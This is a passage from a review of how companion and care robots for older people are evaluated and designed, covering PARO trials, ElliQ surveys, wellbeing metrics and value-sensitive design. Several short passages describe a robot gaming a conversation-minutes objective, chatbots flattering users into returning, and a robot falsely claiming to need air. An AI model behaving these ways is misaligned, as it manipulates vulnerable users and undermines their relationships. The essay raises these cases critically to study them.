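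Researchers can measure these needs with a short questionnaire. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* describes twelve questions, tested on 821 people who used a voice assistant, an exoskeleton, a chatbot or a social robot. Three questions cover autonomy, three cover competence, three cover relatedness to other people, and three cover relatedness to the technology. Separating the two kinds of relatedness is useful for companion robots. A resident who chats happily to a robot but never speaks to her sister could score high on relatedness to the technology and low on relatedness to other people, and an average of the two would hide the low score.

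### Scoring a game with PERMA

*Designing for Flourishing* (Klier and Lugrin, 2025) combines the three needs with PERMA, the psychologist Martin Seligman's measure of well-being. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The combined model is for older people without cognitive impairment.

A designer first chooses whether the robot will help with daily routine or with the user's social, psychological, cognitive or physical life, and then builds the activity around the three needs. A storytelling robot, for example, could let listeners decide what happens next (autonomy), give them small riddles to solve along the way (competence), and encourage them to share the story with their families (relatedness).

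Klier and Lugrin suggest evaluating the activity with an existing questionnaire that has three questions for each part of PERMA. Beforehand, the user answers questions like "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" Afterwards, she says how often she felt joyful during the game with the robot. If the game scores high for engagement and low for positive emotion, the designer knows to work on positive emotion.

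This is a sensible way to improve a quiz, but it is weak evidence that the robot improves anyone's life. Most people probably feel more joyful during a game than in general, whoever or whatever they play with. To find out what the robot adds, researchers would have to compare playing with it to playing the same game on a tablet or with another person.

Klier and Lugrin also considered the psychologist Carol Ryff's model, which has six dimensions: autonomy, environmental mastery (managing one's surroundings), personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life, and self-acceptance. They preferred PERMA partly because they thought a short session with a robot was unlikely to change someone's personal growth, purpose or self-acceptance. They are probably right, but this is also a reason to doubt that short sessions do much for those parts of flourishing. PERMA includes meaning,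 but someone can find a half-hour game meaningful without gaining a purpose in life.

One of their examples shows how a designer could raise a score in a questionable way. A robot could get its user to air the room by saying that it needs fresh air and asking her to open the window, so that she has the satisfaction of looking after it. But the robot doesn't need air, and it could truthfully say that the room is stuffy, even if she then rates the exchange as less meaningful.

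The European Social Fund Plus supported this work. Klier and Lugrin planned to test the model by building at least one activity of each kind. *The design of a home robot to assist older adults*, a small study of another robot, has already drawn on PERMA. In it, 15 older people did four self-reflection exercises with a robot called QTrobot. After all four, 11 reported an improvement in meaning, happiness or the desire to make positive changes. With three measures and four exercises, each person had many chances to report an improvement. The abstract, which the robot's maker has republished, mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have reported the same after four talks with a friend.

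### Measures that look beyond the user

Joan's robot may also affect her niece, her carers and her neighbours. In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Developers who follow it consult users and other people affected, choose indicators from twelve domains such as health, community and work, collect data over time, and use what they learn to improve the product. They would have to consider carers' working days as well as Joan's mood. But the standard is mainly a procedure, and it doesn't settle how to weigh benefits to a user against extra strain on a carer.

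Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a broader set of measures for AI in general. Their "Flourishing Metrics" cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine surveys with other data such as healthcare records. They also propose a "Return on Flourishing", modelled on return on investment:

RoF = (F after − F before) / C

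F is a flourishing score and C is the resources spent. This formula would be misleading for many older people, whose health is declining anyway. Suppose Joan's score falls from 60 to 55 over a winter with the robot, and would have fallen to 48 without it. The formula gives the robot a negative return, although it left her 7 points better off. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the return should reflect what the system itself contributed, which would make the numerator 55 − 48. Nobody can observe the 48, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate it.

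A single score can also hide a serious loss. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards against this and describe an AI benchmark that uses a geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence. If a resident scores 9 for health and 1 for relationships, the ordinary average is 5, but the geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3. The geometric mean reflects the low score better, but her carers would learn more from seeing both scores.

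Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework in a field trial, and they don't claim that an AI system could safely use it as a reward. They also want indicators that organisations can track in real time, because surveys are slow and expensive. These indicators raise the problem of proxies again. For example, they note that greater use of support services may mean that people are doing worse or that they can get help more easily.

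### When minutes of conversation become the objective

Conversation time can stop being a good measure of companionship once a programmer makes it the robot's objective. Otherwise, if people talk to a robot only when they feel like it, those who talk longer may well enjoy its company more. The measure is also easy to collect, because a robot can count the minutes without asking its user anything.

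Suppose Joan and her robot usually chat for 20 minutes in the evening. If the robot offers to ring her friend, she accepts half the time, and then the chat ends after 5 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) Offering the call therefore gives an average of

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 minutes

Software that maximises minutes of conversation with the robot would learn never to offer. It might also learn to bring up Joan's quarrel with her neighbour, because she can talk about that for an hour.

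The programmer could also count the minutes Joan spends talking to her friend. If their calls last 15 minutes, offering one gives an average of 0.5 × (5 + 15) + 0.5 × 20 = 20, the same as not offering. If the calls were shorter, offering one would score lower than not offering, even if the calls were the best part of her day. The programmer could then count each minute with a friend twice, which raises the average for offering a 15-minute call to 27.5. The robot would now offer the call, but it may keep offering calls all evening until the friend stops answering.

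Each change fixes one problem but leaves others. It would be safer to record the minutes without letting the robot try to increase them. If they dropped suddenly, Joan's niece could then find out whether Joan is ill or busy with something new, such as a choir, or whether the microphone has broken.

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use chatbots for three weeks, some more flattering than others. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with seeing people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have thought the flattering version was better. The experiment didn't involve robots, but a companion robot could flatter its user in the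 same way.

The makers of ElliQ already use a measure of this kind. Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" between ElliQ and its user can be classified by how often, how consistently and how deeply the user interacts with it, and in how many ways. A man who talks to ElliQ all day because nobody visits him would score high on this measure whether or not he trusts it.

### PARO in 28 Australian care homes

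Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, ran the largest trial of PARO up to that time, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. The researchers randomised whole homes so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's robot. Nine homes got PARO, ten got a plush toy, and nine continued with usual care. The toy was a PARO with its robotic features disabled, so it looked and felt the same.

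A research assistant gave each resident the seal or the toy for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. The assistant recited a short introduction, then left the resident alone with the seal or toy. In earlier studies, a person had usually stayed to encourage residents, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the person had helped.

The researchers filmed residents and measured how long they showed various emotions and behaviours. Care staff also rated residents' agitation on a questionnaire. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) for the statistically significant differences. An effect size compares the gap between two groups' averages with how much individuals vary. If scores followed a bell curve, a small effect size of 0.2 would mean that a randomly chosen member of the better group did better than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time.

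| Outcome after ten weeks | PARO compared with the toy | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at it | 0.61 more | no object to look at |
| Positive talk | 0.29 more | no object to talk to |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | no significant difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | no significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference |

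PARO was clearly better than the toy at getting residents' attention, but the trial found no significant difference between the two in pleasure or agitation. PARO may have had a small advantage in these that the trial couldn't detect, but it would have been much less obvious than the difference in how much residents looked at it. A company that used engagement as a proxy for well-being would nonetheless conclude that PARO was much better for residents.

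The benefits also faded. In a week-by-week analysis, PARO's advantage over usual care in residents' pleasure fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the advantage had disappeared. Residents may have got used to the seal. Moyle and colleagues suggest that longer or more frequent sessions might have worked differently.

Some residents with PARO were angrier in the first and fifth weeks than residents receiving usual care. In the videos, a small group of residents got angry, though not at the seal itself, for reasons such as PARO interrupting what they were doing, other residents handling it, or the assistant taking it away. Staff could avoid some of this anger by asking whether a resident is busy and letting her keep the seal longer.

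Some of the smallest differences may be due to chance. Residents in the toy group and those receiving usual care differed by 0.20 on neutral expressions after ten weeks, but they had already differed by 0.19 in the first videos, before anyone received a toy. The staff ratings of agitation are also weak evidence, because many staff didn't complete the questionnaire.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial but had no role in running it. PARO's inventor, Shibata, lent five of the seals. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be a good choice when money is limited, and that homes shouldn't use PARO as a substitute for time with staff.

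### Other evidence on PARO

In a further analysis by Moyle's team, residents wore armbands that recorded their movements. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports greater reductions in daytime and night-time steps and in daytime physical activity. Whether that is good depends on the resident. Someone who paces the corridor out of fear may be better off sitting with a robot seal, but someone who walks there for pleasure may lose some strength.

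PARO may also help some residents more than others. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia and family carers* describes an analysis of a ten-week programme, which found that residents with less cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended PARO only for people with low to moderate agitation. This restriction is a problem for care homes, because staff often most want to calm the most agitated residents.

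In *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) enrolled 87 hospital patients with dementia, delirium or both in a trial of PARO, a robotic seal. Forty-five patients spent two one-hour sessions with PARO, and 42 spent the same time with a research assistant. This comparison is more demanding than usual care, because attention from a person can also calm a patient. According to the title, pain and agitation scores fell with PARO, but a fall during the sessions wouldn't by itself show that the seal did better than the assistant.

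Reviews of the wider evidence have reached different but compatible findings. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* found seven PARO studies with significant effects on well-being. Three studies reported that residents' quality of life improved or held steady, usually over seven to ten weeks. Klier and Lugrin cite a 2019 review by Pu and colleagues of randomised trials of social robots for older people, which found no significant effect on quality of life. A few trials can have good results even when the average effect is too small or uncertain to detect, and steady quality of life is a benefit only if it would otherwise have fallen.

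*Increasing efficiency and well-being* also counted more PARO studies about reducing problems such as anxiety, agitation and medication use than about improving well-being directly. Reducing distress may be the most important goal for someone with advanced dementia, but a resident who is no longer distressed may still have nothing she wants to do.

### ElliQ's figures

Most of the figures about ElliQ's benefits come from its maker and its customers. Broadbent and colleagues report a survey of people who had used it for at least 30 days in programmes run by health and ageing organisations. The company approached 278 users and 173 replied. Of those, 80% agreed that ElliQ made them less lonely, 74% reported a clear improvement in their quality of life since it arrived, and 56% agreed it helped them connect with other people.

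The survey had no comparison group, and people who replied had used the robot on more days than people who didn't reply. Among those who replied, 80% felt less lonely. Counting everyone who was asked, the figure would be about 50% if none of the people who didn't reply felt less lonely, and about 87% if all of them did. The survey also missed anyone who gave up the robot in the first month.

ElliQ asked the questions itself, which may have made the answers more favourable. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more highly when the same computer asked for the rating. A lonely user who has grown fond of ElliQ may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped.

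The gap between 80% and 56% means that at least 24% of respondents felt less lonely with ElliQ without agreeing that it helped them connect with anyone else. They may have benefited a great deal, but by Nussbaum's definition the robot hadn't improved their affiliation.

New York State's Office for the Aging reported a much more striking figure, a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This could mean that 95% of them felt less lonely or that their average loneliness fell by 95%, which would be extraordinary for any treatment. Some of the 107 had also taken part in the company's survey, so the two results aren't independent. The state was a customer, so it had reason to hope its programme was working. Broadbent and colleagues call the results promising but say randomised trials are needed to compare robots with other ways of reducing loneliness.

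ElliQ starts conversations, which may help with one psychological need and frustrate another. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, people in other studies found such robots intrusive or patronising, or thought they threatened their independence. A survey that measured only loneliness would miss these reactions.

Studies of some other robots have had comparison groups. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Those with the robot improved significantly in loneliness, isolation and depression compared with those without it. This is better evidence than a customer survey, but the participants must have known whether they had a robot, and two months may be too short for the novelty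 to wear off. The same review describes a study of a Korean companion robot, Hyodol, in which some groups of users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

Researchers still have little evidence on robots compared with other ways of reducing loneliness. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, includes only four robot studies. One was a case study and another relied on interviews. A third, of a parrot-shaped robot that hatched from an egg and grew up, found that loneliness scores differed significantly between people with and without the robot.

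### Humanoid robots and the people who run them

Humanoid robots such as Pepper and the smaller NAO can do more than PARO, including talking, leading exercises and running quizzes. Klier and Lugrin cite a trial by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who reported better emotional well-being after two weeks with Pepper. However, the PARO trial showed that results from the first weeks can fail to predict later ones.

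Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in real care homes, choosing only studies that described the experiences of both residents and carers. They judged the studies by Tronto's four phases of care and found that robots could help with care but could also make it worse. The robots were less attentive than human carers and created extra work for staff. They could also restrict carers' freedom to decide how to do their jobs and make it harder for them to care well.

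Part of the reason is that current social robots usually need a carer to help run the session. A carer might have to fetch the robot, start the quiz, and repeat a resident's answer when the robot mishears it. Meanwhile, she may not notice that another resident has stopped eating. Wright saw similar extra work in Japanese care homes. If researchers measure only the residents who take part in the quiz, they will miss these effects on carers and other residents.

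Yuan and colleagues argue that good care requires designers to work together with carers and robots. A designer who watched a few sessions would quickly see who was repeating things. The review can't show how common or how large the burdens are, because it left out purely quantitative studies. Its database search also excluded papers containing words that begin with "medic", which may have removed relevant studies that mentioned medication. The search ended in March 2022, before most developers had begun to connect robots to large language models.

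Newer robots can converse more freely, but people still have doubts about them. The scoping review of generative AI describes interviews with 17 older people in London and 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. Participants thought the robot could provide company but complained of delays, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. They also worried about privacy and about robots replacing human contact.

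### Looking for flourishing in dementia research

One team of reviewers looked for evidence about flourishing itself in studies of social robots for people with dementia. They found 28 relevant papers from 2013 to 2019, in which PARO was the most common robot. None of the papers used Ryff's account of flourishing directly, so the reviewers sorted the findings under her six dimensions.

The papers most often reported findings about relationships with others, usually that a robot provided company or gave people something to talk about. Fifteen papers had findings related to environmental mastery, such as a robot's ability to detect falls, and twelve had findings about autonomy. Only six dealt with purpose in life, for example by describing residents who enjoyed having something to look after, and three dealt with self-acceptance.

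The reviewers also listed fifteen papers under personal growth, but they counted reductions in anxiety, yelling and pacing as growth. A man who stops yelling may feel much better without having learned or developed anything. Without findings of this kind, the evidence about personal growth would be much weaker.

Mood, agitation and loneliness are all relevant to flourishing. A hedonist would give mood the most weight, and few people would say a frightened or lonely resident is doing well. But a resident could improve on all three and still have fewer visitors, less say over her day and no reason to get up in the morning. Moyle's trial did not measure visits, autonomy or purpose, and ten weeks would have been too short to detect most changes in them.

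Researchers could measure some of them fairly cheaply. In a trial like Moyle's, each home could record how often relatives visited and how long staff sat with each resident, before the robots arrived and a year later. Comparing the homes with and without robots would test Sparrow's prediction and Coeckelbergh's hope.

People with dementia could also help choose what researchers measure. None of the 28 papers used a participatory design, in which the people under study help shape the research. The reviewers recommended trying one. Many people with mild or moderate dementia can say what they enjoy and what annoys them. For someone like Ruth, who can no longer explain what she wants, researchers could ask the people who know her best and watch what she does with her hands when a carer reaches for her top button.

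## Setting goals with users before the robot is built

People who will live with a robot can help decide what it should do before anyone builds it. Some early decisions are very hard to undo. If a company makes a robot without arms, for example, it won't be able to lift people, even if users later say they need that. Value-sensitive design is a well-established way to bring the values of the people affected into these decisions.

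### From a value to part of a machine

Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design for computer systems. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* describes three kinds of investigation that designers repeat throughout a project. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the machine will affect and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, they observe those people and ask what matters to them. In the technical investigation, they check which features of the machine would support or obstruct those values.

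Designers can then draw up a values hierarchy, a tool from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. It has values at the top, norms about what people or machines should do in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Suppose a care home wants a machine to help lift Edith, an invented resident who hasn't been able to get out of bed by herself since her stroke. Part of the hierarchy might look like this:

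| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | nobody should move her before she is ready | the machine stays still until she says yes or nods |
| Safety | the lift shouldn't hurt her weak shoulder | it stops if the sling presses harder than her physiotherapist allows |
| Trust | she should know who is moving her | it moves only while a carer she can see holds down a button |

Each step down adds something that isn't in the level above, so two designers can start from the same value and disagree. A designer who cares about Edith's dignity might decide that nobody should see her in her nightdress, and ask for a machine that works with no carer in the room. Felber and colleagues made a similar argument about washing and using the toilet.

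The hierarchy is more reliable when read from the bottom up, because each requirement serves a norm and each norm serves a value. If an engineer wants to remove the button because it slows the lift down, he can use the hierarchy to see what Edith would lose.

### Lifting a patient, step by step

Value-sensitive design doesn't commit designers to any ethical theory, and critics say this leaves them unable to tell moral values from preferences. *Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) proposed a version for care robots that begins with the ethics of care. It uses the four values that go with Tronto's phases of care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

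Designers look at five things, which a set of slides from the Dutch engineering society, KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, lists as the context, the practice, the actors, the type of robot, and how the four values show up. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* sets out the approach as a series of steps for use throughout the design process. Applied to Edith, they would go roughly as follows:

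1. The designer watches carers lift Edith and records where it happens, who takes part and what they do. In a nursing home she may have the same carers for years, whereas on a hospital ward she might leave on Friday.
2. He works out how each of the four values shows up in the lift as it is now.
3. He lists what the robot can do and how much of the work it would take over. It might strengthen the carer, as a powered suit does, or assist her, or replace her.
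4. He imagines the lift with the robot and goes through the four values again.
5. He compares the versions and recommends changes to the design.

The comparison might come out like this:

| Value | Two carers lift by hand | A machine lifts alone | One carer operates a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | a carer sees her wince | only what the sensors detect | the carer can watch her face, because the machine takes the weight |
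| Responsibility | the carers answer for a bad lift | the machine can't answer for anything | the carer answers for how she uses it, and the maker for faults |
| Competence | good, until the carers tire or hurt their backs | steady, if it can cope with her weak side | steady, if the carer has had training |
| Responsiveness | she says "wait" and they wait | she can stop it only in ways the designer foresaw | she says "wait" and the carer lets go of the button |

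On this analysis, the designer should choose the carer-operated lift and put the button where the carer can reach it while facing Edith.

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) explains why it matters who helps set a robot's goals. It distinguishes goal-directed activities, whose main point is a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, whose main point lies largely in doing them. Driving to work is goal-directed, while meeting friends for a drink is practice-oriented. Lifting a patient is both. It gets her from her bed to her wheelchair at a safe angle and speed, but she is also vulnerable during the lift and learns whether she can trust her carer. If she does, she is more likely to be honest about her symptoms later.

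They conclude that a robot may take over the goal-directed part of a care activity, but not the rest. In Edith's case, the robot could carry her weight while the carer talks to her. The division is less clear when the carer steadies Edith's shoulder and reassures her with the same touch.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the machine. In an Austrian study, a care worker said that some residents were impossible to move "even with fifty people", and that her care home absolutely needed its lifting device. Without a machine, those residents may have to spend the day in bed.

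The four values can miss wider effects. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* argues that the method doesn't adequately address the exploitation of care workers' emotional labour. If the lift saves Edith's carer so much effort that the carer's manager gives her six more residents to comfort, each use of it could still score well on the four values.

Van Wynsberghe later wrote that anyone who wants to use the method outside healthcare must first show that the robot is part of a care practice. A machine that lifts Edith clearly is part of one, but a talking lamp in the flat of a healthy man with no carer may not be.

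### What happened when engineers tried the method

In his Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tested van Wynsberghe's method at a commercial robotics company. He worked on software that controls how a wheeled robot called Tiago moves around people.

Landuyt first interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that they understood the same care values differently. An engineer might think a robot is attentive if it detects everyone within two metres, for instance, while a nurse might want it to notice that someone is upset. He then drew up a values hierarchy that translated the care values into technical limits, so that both groups could see what the values meant for the robot.

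He also found that the original method skipped the stage at which engineers develop the technology. This is a serious gap because somebody chooses the numerical settings during that stage. Whoever set the weight on Joan's health in the earlier example made an ethical decision, but could easily have thought of it as tuning. Landuyt added a procedure for recording technical trade-offs as ethical decisions.

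Finally, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared ways for the robot to move. They judged identical behaviour differently in different care settings, so movement that people approve in one place may need changing in another. The engineers said the tools gave structure to what they already knew. But the work involved only one company and one piece of software, and the engineers' satisfaction isn't evidence of better care.

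### Ten people in Austria

*From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) describes an empirical study that followed van Wynsberghe's method; the researchers knew of no earlier one. They worked with a non-profit care provider in Austria and wanted to understand good care before designing any robot. They accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each, interviewed six, and then held three workshops in a care home, each with one worker and one resident, who used cards to discuss what good care meant. Seven care workers and three residents took part in the interviews and workshops.

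Participants thought good care depended on seeing the same few people and building a routine with them. One resident said she was less afraid when she recognised the carers who came. Workers said they had to negotiate with relatives, whose wishes sometimes differed from those of the person receiving care. Workers also looked after themselves by not bringing their private problems to work.

Technology was already shaping carers' work. One carer who visited people at home wanted to shorten a visit on a rainy day and use the time saved for a longer walk the next day. But she had to explain a short visit in the scheduling software, which still billed the client for the full two hours. A robot that worked to a timetable could easily make this worse.

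The researchers then wrote six short stories, or vignettes, about imaginary robots during one day at a care home. They didn't intend the stories as designs, and they left the conflicts in them unresolved.

| Imaginary robot | What happens | What a designer has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up light | a resident asks whether her favourite carer is coming | whether to support attachments to particular carers |
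| Care planner | it announces a pain assessment that the resident hates discussing | whether a carer can quietly put it off |
| Dish cart | it sometimes rolls on to the next room before the worker has finished | who sets the pace of work |
| Stress monitor | it detects that a carer is upset about a row at home | whether she wants to talk about it at work |
| Tea cart | after weeks of just serving tea, it asks a man why he likes brioche | how quickly a robot should become chatty, if at all |
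| Bedtime reminder | it averages the bedtimes that a woman's children gave | what to do when relatives disagree |

In the bedtime example, the woman has advanced dementia and can't say when she likes to go to bed. If one of her children says eight o'clock and another says ten, nine may be wrong whichever child is right. Averaging the answers also hides the disagreement from the night staff, who could otherwise have tried both bedtimes and watched how she slept.

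The study is a good source of questions for a designer, but it doesn't show how common any of these concerns are. The researchers acknowledge that it mostly reflects the views of care workers. They argue that a small qualitative study should offer insights that people can apply elsewhere rather than figures that represent a whole population. That is a fair defence of the themes, but three residents are very few for a study of what good care means to the people who receive it.

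### From water to coffee in Denmark

Under Integrative Social Robotics, an approach that the philosopher Johanna Seibt proposed, experts from the humanities and social sciences work with engineers from the first day of a project to the last. It has five principles:

- Design interactions between people and robots, and treat the robot as a means to them.
- Involve every relevant discipline throughout.
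- Consider each interaction from the viewpoint of the person, of the partner she is dealing with, and of society.
- Keep checking the design in the place where people will use it.
- Put values first, and let robots do only "what humans should but cannot do".

Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, tried a light version on SMOOTH, a Danish project to develop a care-home robot. Its developers had planned for the robot to serve water, because older people may lose their sense of thirst. As part of ordinary user-centred design, an observer spent 24 hours in the home, and the developers held interviews, focus groups and workshops there. They learned that none of the residents drank water and that carers already knew what each person liked to drink and from which cup. So they changed the goal to serving coffee between meals, to encourage residents to stay and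 talk instead of going back to their rooms.

Experts in psychiatry, ethics, sociology and design then discussed the plans at a workshop in Vienna in 2018, and some answered questions in writing afterwards. They raised problems that the earlier work hadn't resolved. The same robot was to carry drinks and rubbish, which residents might find degrading. It would also turn its back to people when serving them, because its drinks tray was at the back. A tray at the front would have required another laser scanner, costing about €5,000. Residents whom the robot took to lunch might feel they weren't worth a carer's time.

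The last principle caused the most trouble, because human carers already did everything the robot was going to do. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the robot might still comply if there were too few carers and politicians refused to admit foreign workers. "Cannot" would then mean people can't do the work under present policies. This makes the rule much weaker, because a government could satisfy it by running the care system badly.

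The savings the developers estimated conflict with their hope that robots would give carers more time with residents. They calculated that the robot's three tasks took staff about 31.5 hours a day in a home with about 50 residents, and that leasing three robots and hiring one carer to help run them would save the home over a million kroner (about €135,000) a year. The home saves that money only if it stops paying for most of the 31.5 hours, so carers can't also spend those hours with residents.

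### Who takes part, and what changes

The Social Robot Co-Design Canvases, which Minja Axelsson and colleagues published in 2021, need much less time and expertise. They are worksheets that designers and future users fill in together. The ethics worksheet covers topics such as physical safety, data security and users' emotions. Worksheets are harder to use in care, where a user may be too ill to fill one in or may depend on the person sitting next to her.

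| Method | Who takes part | What they produce | A decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-centred value-sensitive design | designers or ethicists, who study carers and the people they look after | a comparison of care with and without the robot | whether a machine lifts alone or a carer operates it |
| Integrative Social Robotics | engineers and other experts together, with feedback from users | a planned interaction and a reason for using a robot | whether to use a robot at all |
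| Co-Design Canvas on Ethics | designers and future users | a completed worksheet | which risks the team deals with before building |

Of the three, only Integrative Social Robotics has a rule that could stop a project. A design team with a grant to develop a robot has a reason to interpret that rule in favor of continuing, so someone outside the team should apply it too.

### ElliQ, a character chosen by its designers

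The makers of ElliQ, the talking table-top companion, decided most of its character themselves. The company's founder drafted a set of principles in 2016, before the product existed, and the team revised them as problems came up. Berlinger and colleagues analyse the resulting code of ethics in an August 2026 preprint. They describe ElliQ as friendly, encouraging and helpful, and say that an internal document sets out what it would never say or do, even if a user asked. The company hasn't published that document, but the preprint gives several examples.

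| What the designers chose | How it limits ElliQ | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about being a robot | it never claims to be human, and reminds a user who seems confused | nothing, since this is fixed |
| Encouragement | it suggests healthy activities without waiting to be asked | which wellness goals to accept |
| Support for human company | it suggests contact with other people and limits how often it starts conversations each day | whether to make the call |
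| Discretion | it doesn't bring up her medication in front of guests | what information it shares, and with whom |
| No role in her finances | it won't open or manage her financial data, even if she asks | nothing, since this is fixed |

Designers have good reason to set some of these traits in advance. A lonely woman may ask ElliQ to pretend to be her late husband, and a designer can reasonably decide that it won't. Making it refuse all requests to handle money also protects her if a nephew tells her what to ask for.

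The team also had to decide whether a relative who pays for ElliQ should have a claim to the data it records. They gave the user control of the data. This decision was much easier to make before thousands of relatives were paying for the robot and might have been disappointed by it.

The designers' starting point is less satisfactory. Their chief executive wrote that they had asked themselves, "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?" That question is addressed to sons and daughters rather than to the parents who would live with the robot. A son may want his mother to have a cheerful robot that gets her walking, while she might prefer one that grumbles about the news with her. She can decline the walk, but the preprint doesn't describe a way for her to choose a less cheerful companion.

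The code also requires ElliQ to act in the user's best interest and to let the user's wishes govern its suggestions "when possible", without settling what happens when the two conflict. A programmer can't tell from this what ElliQ should do when a woman wants to be left alone but would be healthier if she weren't.

Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, studied what the company wrote, which can't show how ElliQ behaves in users' homes. They read the code as rejecting measures that value time with the robot over time with people. That is in tension with the company's idea of classifying users' "trust" by how often and how deeply they interact with ElliQ.

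### Who is missing, and when they arrive

Critics of participatory design complain that users often join after the important decisions have been made. This was partly true of SMOOTH. Its first ideas came from earlier projects, the funder, a research institute and representatives of the care home, and all of those ideas presupposed a robot. One resident asked for longer walks with the robot. The developers didn't expect it to work outdoors, so they limited it to guiding people indoors.

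Fischer and colleagues can reply that they tested only a light version of their approach, and that the full version brings everyone in at the start. The change from water to coffee also shows that even fairly late participation can alter a robot's goal. But nobody seems to have asked the residents what they would do with the money instead of buying a robot.

The choice of participants can matter as much as the timing. In the Austrian study, senior staff helped choose the residents, using cognitive test scores and their own judgement. Staff probably know best who would cope with an hour's discussion, but they may also prefer residents who are easy to get on with over those who complain. The researchers could reduce this problem by inviting every eligible resident.

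People with dementia are the most likely to be left out. The Austrian workshops weren't suitable for anyone with moderate or severe dementia. None of the 28 papers in the review of social robots and dementia had used a participatory design. Many residents in the Danish home couldn't speak for themselves well enough to take part fully, so the developers relied partly on experts and carers.

These stand-ins disagreed about how the robot should look. A psychiatrist suggested that it look like a person or an animal, because people with dementia are more likely to recognise those shapes. In a focus group, professional carers, relatives and the two residents present all preferred a robot that didn't look human. Fischer and colleagues don't say who was right, but they point out that different groups may compete to define what vulnerable people need.

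Developers could show residents with dementia both versions and watch how they react. Someone who can't discuss a robot's face can still smile at it or push it away. This wouldn't require a finished robot, since the Danish developers already used mock-ups in a workshop at the home. But it would show only first reactions, and a face that amuses a resident at first may later frighten her at night.

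### Gathering values without ranking them

A designer who has interviewed everyone may end up with a long list of values and no way to rank them. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* reports the criticism that methods which collect values from the people affected often can't justify putting one above another, while ready-made lists tend to be too vague for a particular case. The paper proposes adding the United Nations' development goals and principles for trustworthy AI. It also separates values to promote from values to respect, which could help a designer decide where to set hard limits. But adding values to the list doesn't help when two that deserve respect conflict, as Edith's safety and privacy can.

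Zhong and Schmiedel asked participants to choose the three most important values for each of a robot's tasks. Designers can learn what people want from these choices, but they still need a reason to follow the majority when a resident disagrees about her own body.

Fischer and colleagues admit that Integrative Social Robotics doesn't say which values come first. They defend this by arguing that values have no fixed order. People find out what matters most in a particular case by working on it together, and they can't get the answer from a manual. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a formula, and it is close to Richardson's view that people specify their ends as they go.

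It is less convincing as an answer to whether the team judged well. The team put the drinks tray on the robot's back because that was cheaper. Perhaps the lower price was worth it, since a robot that no home can afford won't help anyone. But the team could also have prioritized cost simply because it was the easiest consideration to quantify.

A team can guard against this by recording which value was compromised, who decided and why, as Landuyt recommends for technical trade-offs. Residents and carers could then challenge the decision. They would also need a chance to do so after the robot arrives, because the judgements of Landuyt's participants changed with the setting. A resident who approved of a tray in a workshop may feel differently when the robot turns its back to her at breakfast.

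## Changing the goals while the robot is in use

A resident who dislikes how her robot serves coffee can put up with it, send the robot away, or try to change what it does. There are three main ways to revise a robot's goals after delivery. She or a carer can change its settings, its software can infer what she wants from how she behaves, or she and the robot can discuss what it should do.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) calls it customisation when a person changes a robot's settings and personalisation when software makes the change by inference, and points out that real robots often combine the two. People know about a change they make themselves, but with personalisation a robot may gradually stop mentioning walks without anyone having decided that it should.

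### Changing the settings

Settings are the most transparent method, but they take effort and favour people with the time and confidence to use them. Much recent research therefore tries to make robots easier to program.

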